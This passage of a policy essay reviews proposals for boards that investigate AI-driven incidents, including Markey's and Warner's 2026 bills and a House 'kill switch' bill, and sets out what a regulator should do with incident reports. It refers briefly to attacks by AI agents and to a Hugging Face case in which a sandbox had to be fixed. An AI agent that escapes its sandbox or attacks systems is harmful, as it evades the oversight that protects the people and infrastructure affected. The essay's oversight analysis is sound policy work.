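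In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes the official reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The administration kept the executive order that created the board, but had not appointed new members when Lawfare wrote about it.

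A law like the one the Department of Homeland Security proposed in CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have made the board harder to dismantle. But a law does not fully protect a board. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* describes how the administration also fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, which left it without enough members to operate normally. A new board should therefore let its permanent staff finish and publish investigations when seats are empty.

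Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an AI board in September 2026. The Senate would confirm its five members for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could subpoena witnesses and investigate near misses, but it would not assign legal fault.

Those are the right powers, but the board's remit may be too narrow. It would mainly review attacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the board might have to justify an investigation under its separate power to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain. It might have no authority to investigate an agent that harmed people without hacking anything.

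Other proposals differ over who should sit on such a board. A July bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the Department of Commerce, with members from government agencies and outside experts, some affiliated with AI developers. Those affiliated with developers know how the systems work, but they should not help investigate their own companies or direct competitors.

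DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November on a bipartisan bill to create a joint cyber and AI review board, proposed after a series of technology outages. Support from both parties may give it a better chance of passing than Markey's bill. A joint board could also use the same computer forensics staff to investigate ordinary hacks and attacks by AI agents. But AI failures that don't involve hacking would need other specialists, and could easily become a low priority.

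### What the recipient must then do

The hardest lesson to put into law is that somebody has to act on a report. The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI largely agree. The Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond, and GovAI wants someone to check that developers carry out their repairs.

A regulator that receives a report of a listed event should have duties of its own:

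1. Within a day or two, decide whether the danger continues and whether anyone else needs a warning.
2. Within a month, tell the developer what it must fix or explain why no action is necessary.
3. After the deadline for the repair, test whether it works.
4. Publish the outcome, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The second step would have made the FAA explain its response to the controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route. The fourth would let outsiders see which reports the regulator had ignored, a problem the NTSB can expose only after an accident.

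The regulator also needs powers that fit the size of the problem. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow down or shut down a model it considered too dangerous. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out such orders. But a regulator might hesitate to shut down a widely used model over a near miss. In the Hugging Face case, stopping one set of tests until OpenAI had fixed the sandbox would have been enough.

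Sometimes the most useful response to a report is to fix something other than the developer's model. If a report shows that AI can find flaws in widely used free software, the volunteers who maintain that software need help repairing it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a House draft from June 2026 would have provided grants for this work and required AI companies to give maintainers access to models that can find and fix flaws.
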